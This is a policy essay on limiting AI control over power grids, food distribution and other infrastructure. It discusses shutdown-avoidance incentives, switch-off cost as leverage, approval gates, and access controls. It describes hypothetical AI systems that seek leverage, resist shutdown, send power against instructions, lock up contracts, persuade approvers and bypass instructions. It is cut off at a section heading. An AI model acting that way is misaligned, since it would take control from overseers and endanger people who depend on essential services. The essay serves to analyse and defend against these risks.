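# Restricting AI Access to Energy, Food and Critical Infrastructure

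## How an AI system could gain leverage over energy, food and infrastructure

Companies and governments increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to help run power grids, waterworks, transport and food distribution. Some legislators, security agencies and researchers want to restrict that use because they worry that an AI system able to operate, disrupt or withhold an essential service could use its position to resist correction or extract concessions from the people who depend on the service. They have proposed barring AI systems from certain controls, requiring a person to approve certain actions, and keeping the means to shut a system down.

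US law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets whose loss would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The definition comes from the Critical Infrastructures Protection Act of 2001, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) describes in *The Invisible Backbone*. A 2013 presidential directive lists 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, water and transport. Food and agriculture is also on the list but gets much less attention.

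The machinery in these sectors runs on operational technology, the computers and controllers that trip breakers, turn valves and start pumps. The US standards institute NIST defines it as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do, and notes that all critical infrastructures contain some. A program with access to a utility's operational technology can turn off the power, not just read the company's email as it could from the office network.

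Leverage here means the ability to change what people do. An AI system can gain it by threatening to disrupt or withhold something people need. It can also have leverage without threatening anyone, if switching it off would be too disruptive or expensive.

The most serious concern is loss of control. In a report for the research institute RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define this as a situation where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This definition excludes a malfunctioning pump controller. The researchers also warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. This is the main reason access to infrastructure matters to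 loss of control.

Governments have taken up the risk of losing control of AI. California's Senate Bill 53, a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all address it, as Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the safety organisation Apollo Research point out. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, as quoted by Tsinghua CISS, describes a future AI that could "autonomously acquire external resources". The head of Britain's MI5 has spoken of autonomous systems that may evade human oversight, according to the House of Lords Library. Experts' views on how likely loss of control is vary widely, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

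### Why a system might seek resources and avoid shutdown

An AI system with an ordinary long-running goal, such as keeping a city's buses on time, could plan better with more computing power and buy spare parts with more money. It could not keep working towards the goal if someone switched it off. The same things would help with almost any other goal. Bostrom (2012) called this the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these help them achieve their final ones. The argument does not require the agents to be conscious or hostile. By the same logic, an AI system would benefit from a secure supply of electricity and from leverage over the people who can switch it off.

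Instrumental convergence is an argument about incentives, and philosophers dispute it as a forecast. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that Bostrom conflates: that power would raise an agent's chances of reaching many different goals, and that many agents will therefore pursue power. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. An AI system may also have more than one goal. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to work out what a rational agent with randomly selected desires would do, and found only biases towards certain choices, such as those that leave less to chance. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly objects that, without strong further premises,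 the usefulness of avoiding shutdown does not imply that an agent will resist it. Even *The Veto Variable* (2026), which builds on convergence, concedes that the result is "an incentive, not a prediction".

The argument also has a mathematical version. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a simple model world, most ways of shuffling the rewards among its states favour moving to places that keep more options open. A machine that is off can only stay off, so most shuffles favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies by replacing the single "off" state with a large closed network of harmless states, where the agent counts sheep for ever. By the same theorem, most shuffles now favour going there. So either the problem has an easy fix, or counting options is little help in predicting what a real system will do.

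Thorstad's objections are strongest against the claim he targets, that AI systems will seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. Leverage over one regional grid is far less power than that, and a system could seek it without being nearly as single-minded. A system can also gain leverage without seeking it, because an operator comes to depend on the system.

### Three routes to access

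Operators can give an AI system access, the system can break in, or it can get what it needs through people, contracts and purchases.

AI systems usually gain access to infrastructure because someone installs them to do a useful job. For example, *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, from the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC, reports that some modern programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that regulate a single process or production line, already run lightweight predictive models for tasks such as load balancing. These models are narrow. Large language models typically run further up, in the business network, where they may work on data from the plant.

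The best-known intrusions involve human hackers. CISA reported in February 2024 that hackers sponsored by the Chinese state had broken into US critical infrastructure and kept their access. Based on such operations, ARI judges that major adversaries may already be able to disrupt the systems grid operators use to balance supply and demand, and that doing so would give them "significant leverage". An AI system with that ability would gain the same leverage. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests.

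An AI system could also gain leverage through people. Suppose a food company lets an AI agent book its transport. The agent signs exclusive contracts with the only two refrigerated haulage firms in a region, each within its spending limit, and hires a contractor to run the depot. Supermarkets in the region now depend on arrangements that only the agent fully understands, even though it has not hacked anything or been given access to a grid or water system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists money and assistance from people, alongside computing and tools, among the resources that affect what a system can accomplish. A rule about who may operate a substation would not prevent an AI system from gaining leverage this way.

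### Food

Discussions of AI and infrastructure tend to start with the power grid, but food merits separate attention, partly because so much of it spoils and partly because its distribution relies on ordinary commercial software.

On June 5, 2025, intruders got into the systems of United Natural Foods, a wholesale distributor that supplies Whole Foods and other American grocers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the company had to process orders by hand and that the attack interrupted food supplies to shops across the country. Many stores ran out of certain items, according to Fortune (2025), which also described empty shelves at the British grocery chain Co-op after a separate cyberattack. People carried out the United Natural Foods attack, not an AI system, but it is relevant because the intruders could keep food off the shelves through the software that matched orders to deliveries, without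 needing a farm, lorry or warehouse.

The second case concerns farm machinery. CNN reported on May 1, 2022 (carried by CTV News as *Russians plunder US$5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*) that Russian troops had emptied a John Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol, taking 27 machines worth nearly $5 million, and shipped the equipment more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where they found it locked. The German broadcaster DW noted that CNN relied on one unnamed source, so the details deserve some caution. Here too, people were responsible, since the dealership itself disabled the machines remotely, according to the trade magazine Farm Equipment (2022).

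The remote lock that kept thieves from starting a stolen combine harvester could also keep farmers from starting their own. If a manufacturer or dealer handed the management of its fleet to an AI system, the system would control that lock. A farmer whose combine will not start in harvest week cannot wait long for a court or a technician.

A system could also gain leverage over food without direct access to the food supply. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a chain in which electricity supports communications, communications support logistics, and logistics sustain food distribution. They add that alternative suppliers and emergency procedures can stop a failure before it spreads through the whole chain.

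### Dependence in both directions

Infrastructure increasingly relies on AI, which itself relies on infrastructure. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) traces this mutual dependence through power, water and telecommunications. According to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), a single data centre draws tens to hundreds of megawatts. It also needs cooling and high-capacity optical links. Most AI data centres keep only short-term backup power, ARI reports, and even one with its generators running cannot deliver any service if someone cuts its external fibre.

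People could in principle stop a misbehaving AI system by cutting off its electricity, but doing so could disrupt other services. ARI points out that if large data centres disconnect from the grid without warning, the sudden loss of load can destabilise a whole region's power. Many sectors also use the same few underlying models, so withdrawing one could disrupt a bank, a utility and a freight company at the same time. And if the system balances the grid, cutting its power would leave operators without it when they most need help keeping the grid stable.

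### What it costs to switch a system off

The switch-off cost is what an operator loses by removing an AI system from a service that depends on it. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organisation with no workable alternative can find it hard to switch the system off, even if it keeps its legal authority and its physical access to the machine.

In an example with invented numbers, a utility serves a steady load of 500 megawatts and uses an AI system to balance supply and demand. Without the system, staff can run 70% of the load by hand, which leaves 150 megawatts unserved. Each undelivered megawatt-hour costs the utility and its customers $5,000, and a replacement system takes ten days to install. Switching off the AI system would therefore cost 150 megawatts × 240 hours × $5,000 per megawatt-hour, or $180 million.

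Suppose the system has begun sending power to one large customer against instructions. This costs $1 million a day, or $10 million over the same ten days. There is also some chance, *p*, that leaving the system in place leads to a wider blackout costing $2 billion, so the expected cost of tolerating it is $10 million plus *p* × $2 billion. That equals the cost of shutting the system down when *p* is 8.5%. A manager who estimates *p* at 2% expects to lose $50 million by waiting and $180 million by shutting it down, and so will probably wait. The difference, $130 million, is a rough measure of the system's leverage, because the system could take about that much more, without making any threat, before the utility would do better to shut it down.

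| Load staff can run by hand | Switch-off cost | Chance of disaster at which switching off pays |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | $30 million | 1% |
| 70% | $180 million | 8.5% |
| 60% | $240 million | 11.5% |

*All figures are invented for illustration.*

The result depends mostly on the share of the system that staff can run by hand, and that share can change. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. A utility that waits a year may fall to the bottom row of the table. The example also assumes that manual operation is safe, and it ignores that a real utility would cut off its least urgent customers first, which would reduce the losses.

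The closest real figure for the cost of withdrawing an AI system comes from the cyberattack on United Natural Foods. SecurityWeek reported that the company estimated the attack would reduce annual net sales by $350 million to $400 million and net income by $50 million to $60 million before insurance, even though it had a manual fallback. A planned withdrawal should cost less because the operator can choose the day and prepare.

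People who take the problem seriously have proposed four responses. One is to limit access, so that AI systems never hold the most important controls. Another is to let operators adopt AI but require them to keep working backups, which in the example means raising the 70% towards 100%. A third is to restrain AI development. Its supporters believe a capable enough system will get around any limits people set. The fourth is to keep both the physical ability to shut a system down and the legal authority to order it.

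## The case for limiting what AI systems control

An AI system that can only answer questions cannot open a circuit breaker, however intelligent it is, but the same system can if a utility connects it to the switching controls. Supporters of access limits conclude that policy should address what AI systems control before it addresses how intelligent they are.

One practical argument for limiting what AI systems control is that regulators can do so without waiting for researchers to agree on which abilities are dangerous, which may take a long time. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that researchers disagree about which abilities an AI system would need to cause a loss of control, which smaller skills make up each ability, and at what level an ability becomes dangerous. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend acting on things people already decide: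 where to deploy a system, which tools and resources it can reach, and what it may do with them. For example, a system might be allowed to read a social media site but not to post there. They would give each system only the tools and permissions its task requires, and would keep AI out of a few roles, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits. They still think a framework based on capabilities would be ideal, and they doubt that their own limits will hold in the long run.

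Access limits could also work without any progress on making AI systems trustworthy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), loss of control would require an AI system that can undermine human control, tends to use that ability, and is deployed where it has the opportunity. The opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are (energy grids are one of the report's examples), what the AI system can reach, and what it is allowed to do. If ability, tendency and opportunity are all necessary, removing the opportunity is enough to prevent loss of control.

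Some people hold this view because they doubt that superintelligence is a useful idea. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor split intelligence into capability and power, and expect people and organisations to keep most of the control even when AI is very advanced. The biologist and data scientist Luuk reaches a similar policy from a harder case in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). He assumes that someone has already built a superintelligent system and works out what else it would need.

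### Intelligence, knowledge and control

Luuk defines intelligence as skill at picking hypotheses that turn out to be right. To compare two systems, he gives them the same information and the same amount of computation and counts how many of their proposals pass a test. Knowledge is what a system can look up without running new experiments or gaining new permissions. Control is the set of actions it can carry out with its current tools, permissions and physical access. Hacking into a database therefore counts as a gain in control, which then increases the system's knowledge.

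He scores each from 0 to 1 and writes a system's competence, meaning its real-world impact, as

IKC + KC + C

where I is intelligence, K is knowledge and C is control. The first term covers things the system has to work out for itself. The second covers known procedures, which a system can follow without being clever. The third covers the effects of raw authority, which requires neither intelligence nor knowledge.

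A brilliant adviser with I = 1, K = 0.8 and C = 0.1 has a competence of 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.1 = 0.26. A dull controller with I = 0.2, K = 0.5 and C = 0.9 scores 0.09 + 0.45 + 0.9 = 1.44, more than five times as much.

The formula guarantees this result, so the support for it has to come from the assumptions behind the formula. The sum equals C × (1 + K + IK), and the part in brackets always lies between 1 and 3. Intelligence and knowledge together can therefore at most triple the impact of a given amount of control, and a system with no control has no impact. Luuk calls the formula an accounting device, not a calibrated law, and says that other formulas would serve if they equal zero in the same cases.

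He defends these claims with historical examples. Archimedes was as brilliant as later mathematicians and physicists but could not have discovered relativity, because he lacked the algebra, astronomical observations and experimental results that led to it. Autocrats of ordinary ability have done enormous harm because they controlled armies, budgets and officials. Both examples are fair, but the second also raises a difficulty, because some autocrats inherited their power while others schemed to get it. If an intelligent system can gain more control through persuasion or hacking, limiting its control today does not determine how much it will have later.

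### What a fast catastrophe would require

Luuk breaks a rapid AI catastrophe into six conditions. "Fast" here means minutes to a couple of weeks, and "slow" means months to years.

- **T1:** A superintelligent system exists.
- **T2:** It already has the knowledge it needs (T2a), or it does not (T2b).
- **T3:** If it lacks the knowledge, it gets it quickly (T3a) or slowly (T3b).
- **T4:** It turns knowledge into control over something catastrophic quickly (T4a) or slowly (T4b).
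- **T5:** With enough knowledge and control, it becomes able to cause a catastrophe.
- **T6:** It misuses that ability quickly (T6a), eventually (T6b) or never (T6c).

A fast catastrophe follows if T1, T4a, T5 and T6a all hold and the system either has the knowledge from the start (T2a) or gets it quickly (T2b and T3a). Luuk presents this as one sufficient route and accepts that there may be others, including accidents.

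Much of his paper concerns T3. He argues that even a superintelligence has to wait for the results of physical experiments. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but detected it only in 2012. This wait would slow down a system that needed to invent a new weapon, but it gives a power grid very little protection, because the breakers already exist and manuals explain how to use them. Luuk uses the term "disaster waiting to happen" for cases like this, where dangerous machinery sits behind a narrow authorisation boundary. The outcome then depends on T4a, the system's ability to cross that boundary quickly.

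The route also requires T1, so a ban on superintelligence would block the route too. Luuk answers that a less intelligent system with enough control can still do harm, since it needs only procedures or authority. An ordinary program with permission to disconnect every substation in a region would be dangerous without meeting T1.

The chain leaves out slow routes, such as a utility that hands over one control after another for years until it depends on the AI system. This is more a gap in the chain than an argument against access limits, since limits could apply to each decision to hand over control.

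### How much faster a capable system can work

Luuk then asks how much time superior intelligence saves. An agent, here a program that chooses and carries out actions, has a pool of hypotheses about how to do something, and a fraction *r* of them are productive. The agent tests them one at a time, and each test takes the same amount of time regardless of which agent runs it.

Intelligence is a number *b* between 0 and 1, the probability that the agent picks the best productive hypothesis. Otherwise, it picks at random and succeeds with probability *r*. Its chance of success on each test is therefore *b* + (1 − *b*)*r*.

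If each test succeeds with probability *s*, the average number of tests until the first success is 1/*s*. An agent with intelligence *b*₁ is thus faster than one with intelligence *b*₂ by the ratio

M = [*b*₁ + (1 − *b*₁)*r*] / [*b*₂ + (1 − *b*₂)*r*]

Suppose a capable agent has *b*₁ = 0.9, a regular agent has *b*₂ = 0.1, and one hypothesis in ten in the pool is productive (*r* = 0.1). The capable agent succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91, and the regular agent with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The capable agent is therefore about 4.8 times as likely to succeed (0.91/0.19).

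| Productive fraction, *r* | Average tests, capable agent | Average tests, regular agent | Speed ratio, M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 9.2 | 8.3 |
| close to 0 | 1.1 | 10 | 9.0 |

*Calculated from the formula, with b₁ = 0.9 and b₂ = 0.1.*

The ratio can never exceed *b*₁/*b*₂, which is 9 here. The capable agent's advantage grows as the search gets harder, because the regular agent wastes more time while the capable agent's time hardly changes. Luuk sees a dilemma for people who expect a sudden takeover, because intelligence gives a large advantage only on hard problems, and hard problems in the physical world tend to require slow tests.

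The cap depends on the weaker agent, though. Against an agent that picks almost at random, with *b*₂ = 0.0009, the same capable agent could be up to 1,000 times faster. Perfect intelligence in the model also means always choosing the best available test, whereas a real superintelligence might devise a new test that uses fewer resources or settles many hypotheses at once. Luuk replies that someone would have to validate the new method first, but he acknowledges that later tests could then be much faster and that his model leaves this out.

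### What approval gates did in the simulation

To see how approval gates affect the advantage, Luuk simulated a search with 100 dimensions, each representing a hypothesis. Confirming one hypothesis can unlock others, as inventions do, and the agent finishes once it has made every available gain. He ran six scenarios 100 times each, with agents at five levels of intelligence. A test takes one unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 in the physical ones. Both types include a version with ten gates, placed on the hypotheses that unlock the most others. Passing a gate takes 20 times as long as an ordinary test in the digital scenario and five times as long in the physical one.

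| Scenario | Regular agent (*b* = 0.1) | Capable agent (*b* = 0.9) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge already available | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| The same, with three added duds per real hypothesis | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital, no gates | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, ten gates | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical, no gates | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, ten gates | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

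*Average completion times in Luuk's simulation, in units of one digital test.*

In the digital scenario, gates cut the capable agent's advantage over the regular agent from 8.6 to 2.8 times, and its advantage over the almost random agent from 77.2 to 18.0 times. Luuk concludes that gates disproportionately slow the most capable systems. This is an attractive property in a safety measure, because most safeguards seem likely to work worse as the system they restrain gets smarter.

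Approval waits narrow the gap between fast and slow agents, mostly because the same wait is a larger share of a short job. If one agent needs 86 hours for a job and another needs 10, the second is 8.6 times as fast. If both must also wait 30 hours for an approval, they take 116 and 40 hours, and the ratio falls to 2.9. The wait adds about a third to the slower agent's time but quadruples the faster agent's. Luuk adds that his capable agent puts off the slowest approvals, finishes everything else quickly, and then has to wait for them all at the end.

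Computer scientists call this effect Amdahl's law: the part of a job that nobody can speed up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. In the example, 30 of the slower agent's 116 hours are waiting time, so even an infinitely fast agent could be only about 3.9 times as fast (116/30). *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same mathematics to people working with AI agents, with human thinking as the part that does not speed up. It also mentions a counterpoint, Gustafson's law, under which extra capacity can go into doing more jobs in the same time. An agent waiting for one approval could prepare hundreds of other requests, which would make the reviewers' job harder than in the simulation.

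"Disproportionately" is also easy to misread, because it holds only for the relative slowdown. The gates made the capable agent take 4.9 times as long and the regular agent only 1.6 times as long, but they added 41 units to the capable agent's time and about 56 to the regular agent's. The capable agent still finished first, and its lead grew from about 80 units to about 95.

For an operator, the race between two agents matters less than whether staff have time to notice a problem and step in. The simulated gates are probably too weak for that purpose, since each takes only as long as 20 tests. If a digital test takes one second and a human approval takes an hour, one gate takes as long as 3,600 tests. A job that would otherwise take about ten seconds then takes more than an hour, whichever agent does it.

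### What the simulation leaves open

All of this assumes that the agent has to go through the gate. The simulated agent can postpone a gate but cannot forge an approval, trick a reviewer or find another way in. An operator therefore cannot use the simulation to determine whether a capable system would get past a real gate, which is the question in T4a.

The simulated gates also let every agent run its test once it has spent the required time, so the results show only the effect of delay. In this respect the simulation understates what real gates can do, because a person who reviews a request to black out a city can refuse it. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, that person needs adequate information, competence, time, and a practical ability to refuse. A reviewer who approves everything by habit does little more than add a delay, like the gates in the simulation.

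Luuk says that his model illustrates the consequences of his framework and is not an empirical model, and he does not fit it to deployed AI systems. It leaves out competition between companies and gives agents no way to gain knowledge by reasoning alone. Repeating the experiment with other random seeds gave similar results, so they were not a fluke of the random numbers, but this does not make the model's assumptions more realistic.

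The simulation gives weaker support to Luuk's other proposal, restricting what AI systems know. He says that even superintelligent agents take longer in the scenarios where they start with little knowledge. That is true of the physical scenarios and the one with digital gates. But in the digital scenario without gates, the capable agent started with 10% of the knowledge and finished in 10.5 units, slightly sooner than in the two scenarios where it started with 70%. Those scenarios also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of knowledge. Luuk mentions a better-matched test in which less knowledge did lengthen the search, but he does not give the figures. Keeping network diagrams and passwords away from an AI system is still sensible, but more because it is ordinary security practice than because of this simulation.

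### Why not limit intelligence instead?

The same table complicates the case for gates, because limiting the agent's intelligence slows it more than gates do. In the digital scenario, adding gates raises the capable agent's time from 10.5 units to 51.5, while replacing it with the regular agent, without gates, raises the time to 90.3. In the physical scenario, gates roughly double the time, and lower intelligence multiplies it by almost nine.

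Luuk chose the length of the delays, and the order would reverse if the gates took an hour instead of 20 seconds. The simulation therefore cannot rank the two policies without realistic figures for both.

Luuk recognises the objection and answers it with another dilemma. If AI improves itself very quickly, nobody will be able to reduce a running system's intelligence in time, so the containment has to be in place beforehand. If it improves slowly enough for people to intervene, limits on control and knowledge also have time to work. He adds that a deliberately weakened system is less useful, that someone else may build a stronger one, and that even a weak system can do harm if it has enough control.

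The last point is the strongest. The dilemma applies only to people who want to weaken a system that already exists. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues for never building such a system. The paper says companies and governments are racing because they equate intelligence with power and expect to wield that power themselves, but no human institution can reliably control a superintelligence. A limit on development would be in place before the system exists, as Luuk says containment must be. His remaining objection, that someone else may build the system anyway, is about whether countries can enforce such a limit, and they would have to enforce limits on access too.

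*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats limits on autonomy, generality and intelligence as parts of one toolkit for safety-critical work. A future self-driving car might drive better than any person, without supervision, yet pose a negligible risk of loss of control because it can do little besides drive. A utility could combine limits on generality and autonomy by balancing its load with a narrow program that cannot draft contracts, send email or hack other systems, and by requiring approval for the program's largest actions.

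### Persuasion and purely digital systems

An AI system that cannot open a gate itself might persuade someone to open it. Luuk replies that persuading one person should not be enough. If two people must separately check a dangerous action, and the second confirms the request through a channel the AI system cannot reach, the system cannot gain control through a single conversation.

In a hypothetical case where a system has a 10% chance of talking any one employee into a dangerous approval, its chance of persuading two independently is 1%. But if it can try 100 different pairs, the chance that at least one attempt works is about 63%. Luuk accepts that repeated attempts will break weak arrangements faster. The protection therefore depends on limiting the number of attempts and ensuring that failed ones are reported. It also depends on the two employees being independent, which they are not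 if both rely on the same false alarm.

Purely digital systems are harder to protect because tests in them run at computer speed, without the delays that slow down physical research. Luuk agrees that an AI system could escalate quickly in such a setting, and says this makes limits on control more important. He proposes to "put physics in the loop", for example by requiring a physical key or several people's authorisation before a critical action can go ahead.

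He also says that neither limits on control nor limits on knowledge will stop a system that gets past the safeguards before anyone can respond and then acts at once. His examples are machine-speed financial transfers and changes to cloud computing made with stolen or misused credentials. Parts of the food supply, such as wholesalers' ordering software and the remote locks on farm machinery, look vulnerable in the same way. Ordering software can cancel ten thousand deliveries without anyone turning a key. A company could require a key for unusually large changes, but it would have to set the threshold high enough that fresh food does not spoil while a change waits for a manager.

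Luuk concedes that limits on control would be futile if every complex system had a flaw that a superintelligence was bound to find. He also expects commercial pressure against gates, because they slow down useful work.

### What Luuk recommends

He makes recommendations to four groups, including policymakers and developers. Policymakers should require audits of what AI systems with infrastructure access can actually do, as well as separation of duties and hardware-backed approval for the most critical actions. Developers should treat access to tools as the main source of risk. Their models should give advice by default, and any ability to act alone should come with explicit approval, rate limits and logs.

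Companies that run infrastructure should divide up sensitive knowledge so that no single system holds all of it, and should bring back delays and staged approvals for critical digital actions. For example, a grid operator might let an AI system adjust flows within a narrow band on its own, but require two engineers to approve before it disconnects a substation.

The audits would have to cover more than written permissions. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a system's technical access may exceed what anyone has authorised, and that operators may expand its role after it is installed. An audit on the first day would miss an old password that still works and any task added later.

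Luuk's last recommendation is for researchers to measure the speed advantage and the effect of gates on real AI agents, in settings where feedback arrives at different speeds. He also wants them to build and test gates with a physical step. Such tests could let the agent look for a way around the gate, which his simulation does not allow.

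## How access limits and capability gates work

The gates in Luuk's simulation only add delay. On a real site, the barriers are firewalls, passwords, staff procedures and relays, and a command from an AI system has to pass several of them before any machine moves. *SoK*, a survey of frontier AI in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "bounded deployment" for an AI system whose authority, connections and potential damage the operator has deliberately restricted.

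For example, an AI system that forecasts demand might command a grid battery, which can deliver up to 20 megawatts (MW), to raise its output by 15 MW. The layers below are listed in roughly the order they would apply to that command. Few sites would use them all, because some rule out others.

### Between the model and the machine

Utilities try to separate the network that runs their equipment from the office network and the internet. If the AI system runs on the office network and that network has no path to the battery's controller, the command can't reach the controller. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends using an allowlist where possible, so that the network blocks an AI agent from contacting any address not on the list.

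Separation fails when someone leaves a path open. Greig (2026) reported in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* that attackers recently hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices had no good reason to be on the internet, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with office equipment. Suppliers can also open new paths, because some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore advise operators to ask whether the AI can run on site, and to settle in advance when they can turn it off.

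A one-way data link lets an AI system receive data from a plant but not send commands to it. The strictest version is a data diode, which has a transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other, so no signal can travel back. A looser version uses software to push selected readings out of the plant, and the AI system never opens a connection inwards. CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer these designs because they keep the AI system from becoming a permanent route into the plant. A one-way link would block the 15 MW command along with every useful command, so it suits forecasting and maintenance but not balancing a grid. It also doesn't protect data that has left the plant. If a supplier trains a model on a plant's readings, the model may retain them for years.

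Under an advisory arrangement, the AI system recommends the extra 15 MW and a staff member decides whether to enter it. CISA and ASD's ACSC give the example of a maintenance system that can read a plant's data but cannot change anything. The system recommends when to take equipment out of service, a separate statistical check flags odd recommendations, and a log records everything. A mistake might mean replacing a part too early.

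Bad advice from an AI assistant could cause damage on a power grid even if the assistant controls no switches. Thapa and colleagues imagine an electricity transmission company whose assistant relies on documents that an attacker has corrupted. The assistant recommends an unsafe switching action, and a rushed operator accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. The best protection is to check advice against something the assistant cannot influence, such as a separate voltage reading or an engineer's inspection of the equipment.

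An AI system that runs the battery directly needs permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, using credentials that expire when the job is done, and checking them again at every request. For the battery, that could mean permission to set this one site's output for the next hour, with no access to user accounts, protection settings or the system's own limits, so anyone who stole the credentials could do little with them.

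However, permissions do not take an action's purpose into account. In one of the guidance's hypothetical cases, a company lets an agent write to any file on its devices so that it can install updates. When an insider asks it to install a patch and delete the firewall logs, it does both because its permissions cover both. Narrower permissions would have protected the logs, but they would not stop an agent from discharging the battery at the worst possible moment, because that takes the same permission as discharging it at the right one.

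A cap limits the damage from a badly timed command. If an AI system may change a battery's output by no more than 5 MW without approval, a command to change it by 15 MW fails. But if the cap applies to each command separately, three 5 MW commands can produce the same change. A better rule keeps the output within 5 MW of a staff-approved schedule and limits how quickly the output can change.

The cap has to be built into the controller or another device outside the AI system. NIST sensibly recommends telling agents clearly what they may and may not do, but the Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may bypass such instructions to achieve their objectives. Because caps only limit changes, they also don't prevent harm from inaction, such as a battery staying idle while a power station fails.

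For changes above the cap, the operator can require two engineers to approve the command separately, as Luuk proposes. This also guards against a careless or dishonest employee. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests instead that several AI agents must agree on actions with moderate stakes, and that a person must also approve those with high stakes. But agents built on the same model may all make the same mistake, so requiring several of them to agree could add little protection. The Directorate also says that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

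Approval is too slow for some of the battery's most valuable uses. When a power station trips, the battery may have to respond within seconds, before two engineers could read the request. The operator can either approve that response in advance, within limits, or give up using the battery for emergencies.

The last layer is a safety device that works independently of the AI system, such as a relay that disconnects the battery when the current gets too high. If the device is hard-wired, no software can override it, and it works even if every earlier layer has failed. But many modern relays are small computers whose settings engineers can change over a network, so they are independent only if the AI system cannot reach those settings. CISA and ASD's ACSC say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

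Safety devices protect equipment and the people near it, but not customers who need the power. A relay can stop a battery from overheating, but it cannot make the battery deliver electricity. For many machines, "off" is the safe state, so an AI system that withholds a service may never trip a safety device. None of the layers above closes this gap, which is serious if the worry is that an AI system could gain leverage by withholding a service. An operator needs another way to run the equipment, which is why CISA and ASD's ACSC ask for a means of reverting to conventional automation or manual control.

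### When every site stays within its limit

Now suppose 100 battery sites, belonging to several companies, use the same model under the same 5 MW cap. An unexpected 5 MW change at one site is harmless. If all 100 sites make the same change at once, the total is 500 MW, as much as the load of the utility in the earlier example, even though every site stayed within its cap. If they all swing from 5 MW above schedule to 5 MW below it, the total change is 1,000 MW.

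The danger comes from the sites acting alike, because unrelated errors mostly cancel out. Suppose each site is off by 5 MW, and is equally likely to be too high or too low. The typical combined error of *n* sites, measured as a standard deviation, is then

5 × √(*n* × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]) MW

where ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two sites. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical.

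| Correlation between sites, ρ | Typical combined error of 100 sites |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 MW |
| 0.05 | 122 MW |
| 0.2 | 228 MW |
| 0.5 | 355 MW |
| 1 | 500 MW |

*Calculated from the formula, with invented figures for the batteries.*

Even a correlation of 0.05, which an engineer looking at two sites would probably never notice, more than doubles the total. A shared model could raise the correlation much further, since one faulty update or one misread weather forecast would affect every site at once. If the model were pursuing a goal of its own, its copies might also make the same choice everywhere without communicating.

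Thapa and colleagues call this common-mode exposure. They note that operators can also share a software library, a document store or an update channel without knowing it, because the tools for listing what an AI system depends on are still immature. It is much less clear how often such failures spread in practice. Of the 226 sources left in the survey after screening, 157 deal with new capabilities for attack and defence, and only 23 with failures spreading between systems. The researchers call the evidence on spread comparatively sparse, partly because such cascades are hard to observe.

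A grid operator could cap the total, allowing all the batteries that use one model to change their combined output by up to 50 MW without approval. But batteries are most useful when they respond together to a failed power station, and the cap would hold back 450 MW of a 500 MW response until someone approved it. Companies could instead install updates at ten sites at a time, or use different models, though models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes.

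Someone also has to know which sites share a model. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to make suppliers disclose what AI their products contain and where the models run. Each company then learns about its own equipment, but the grid operator still doesn't learn which sites share a model across all the companies.

### Permissions that are safe only one at a time

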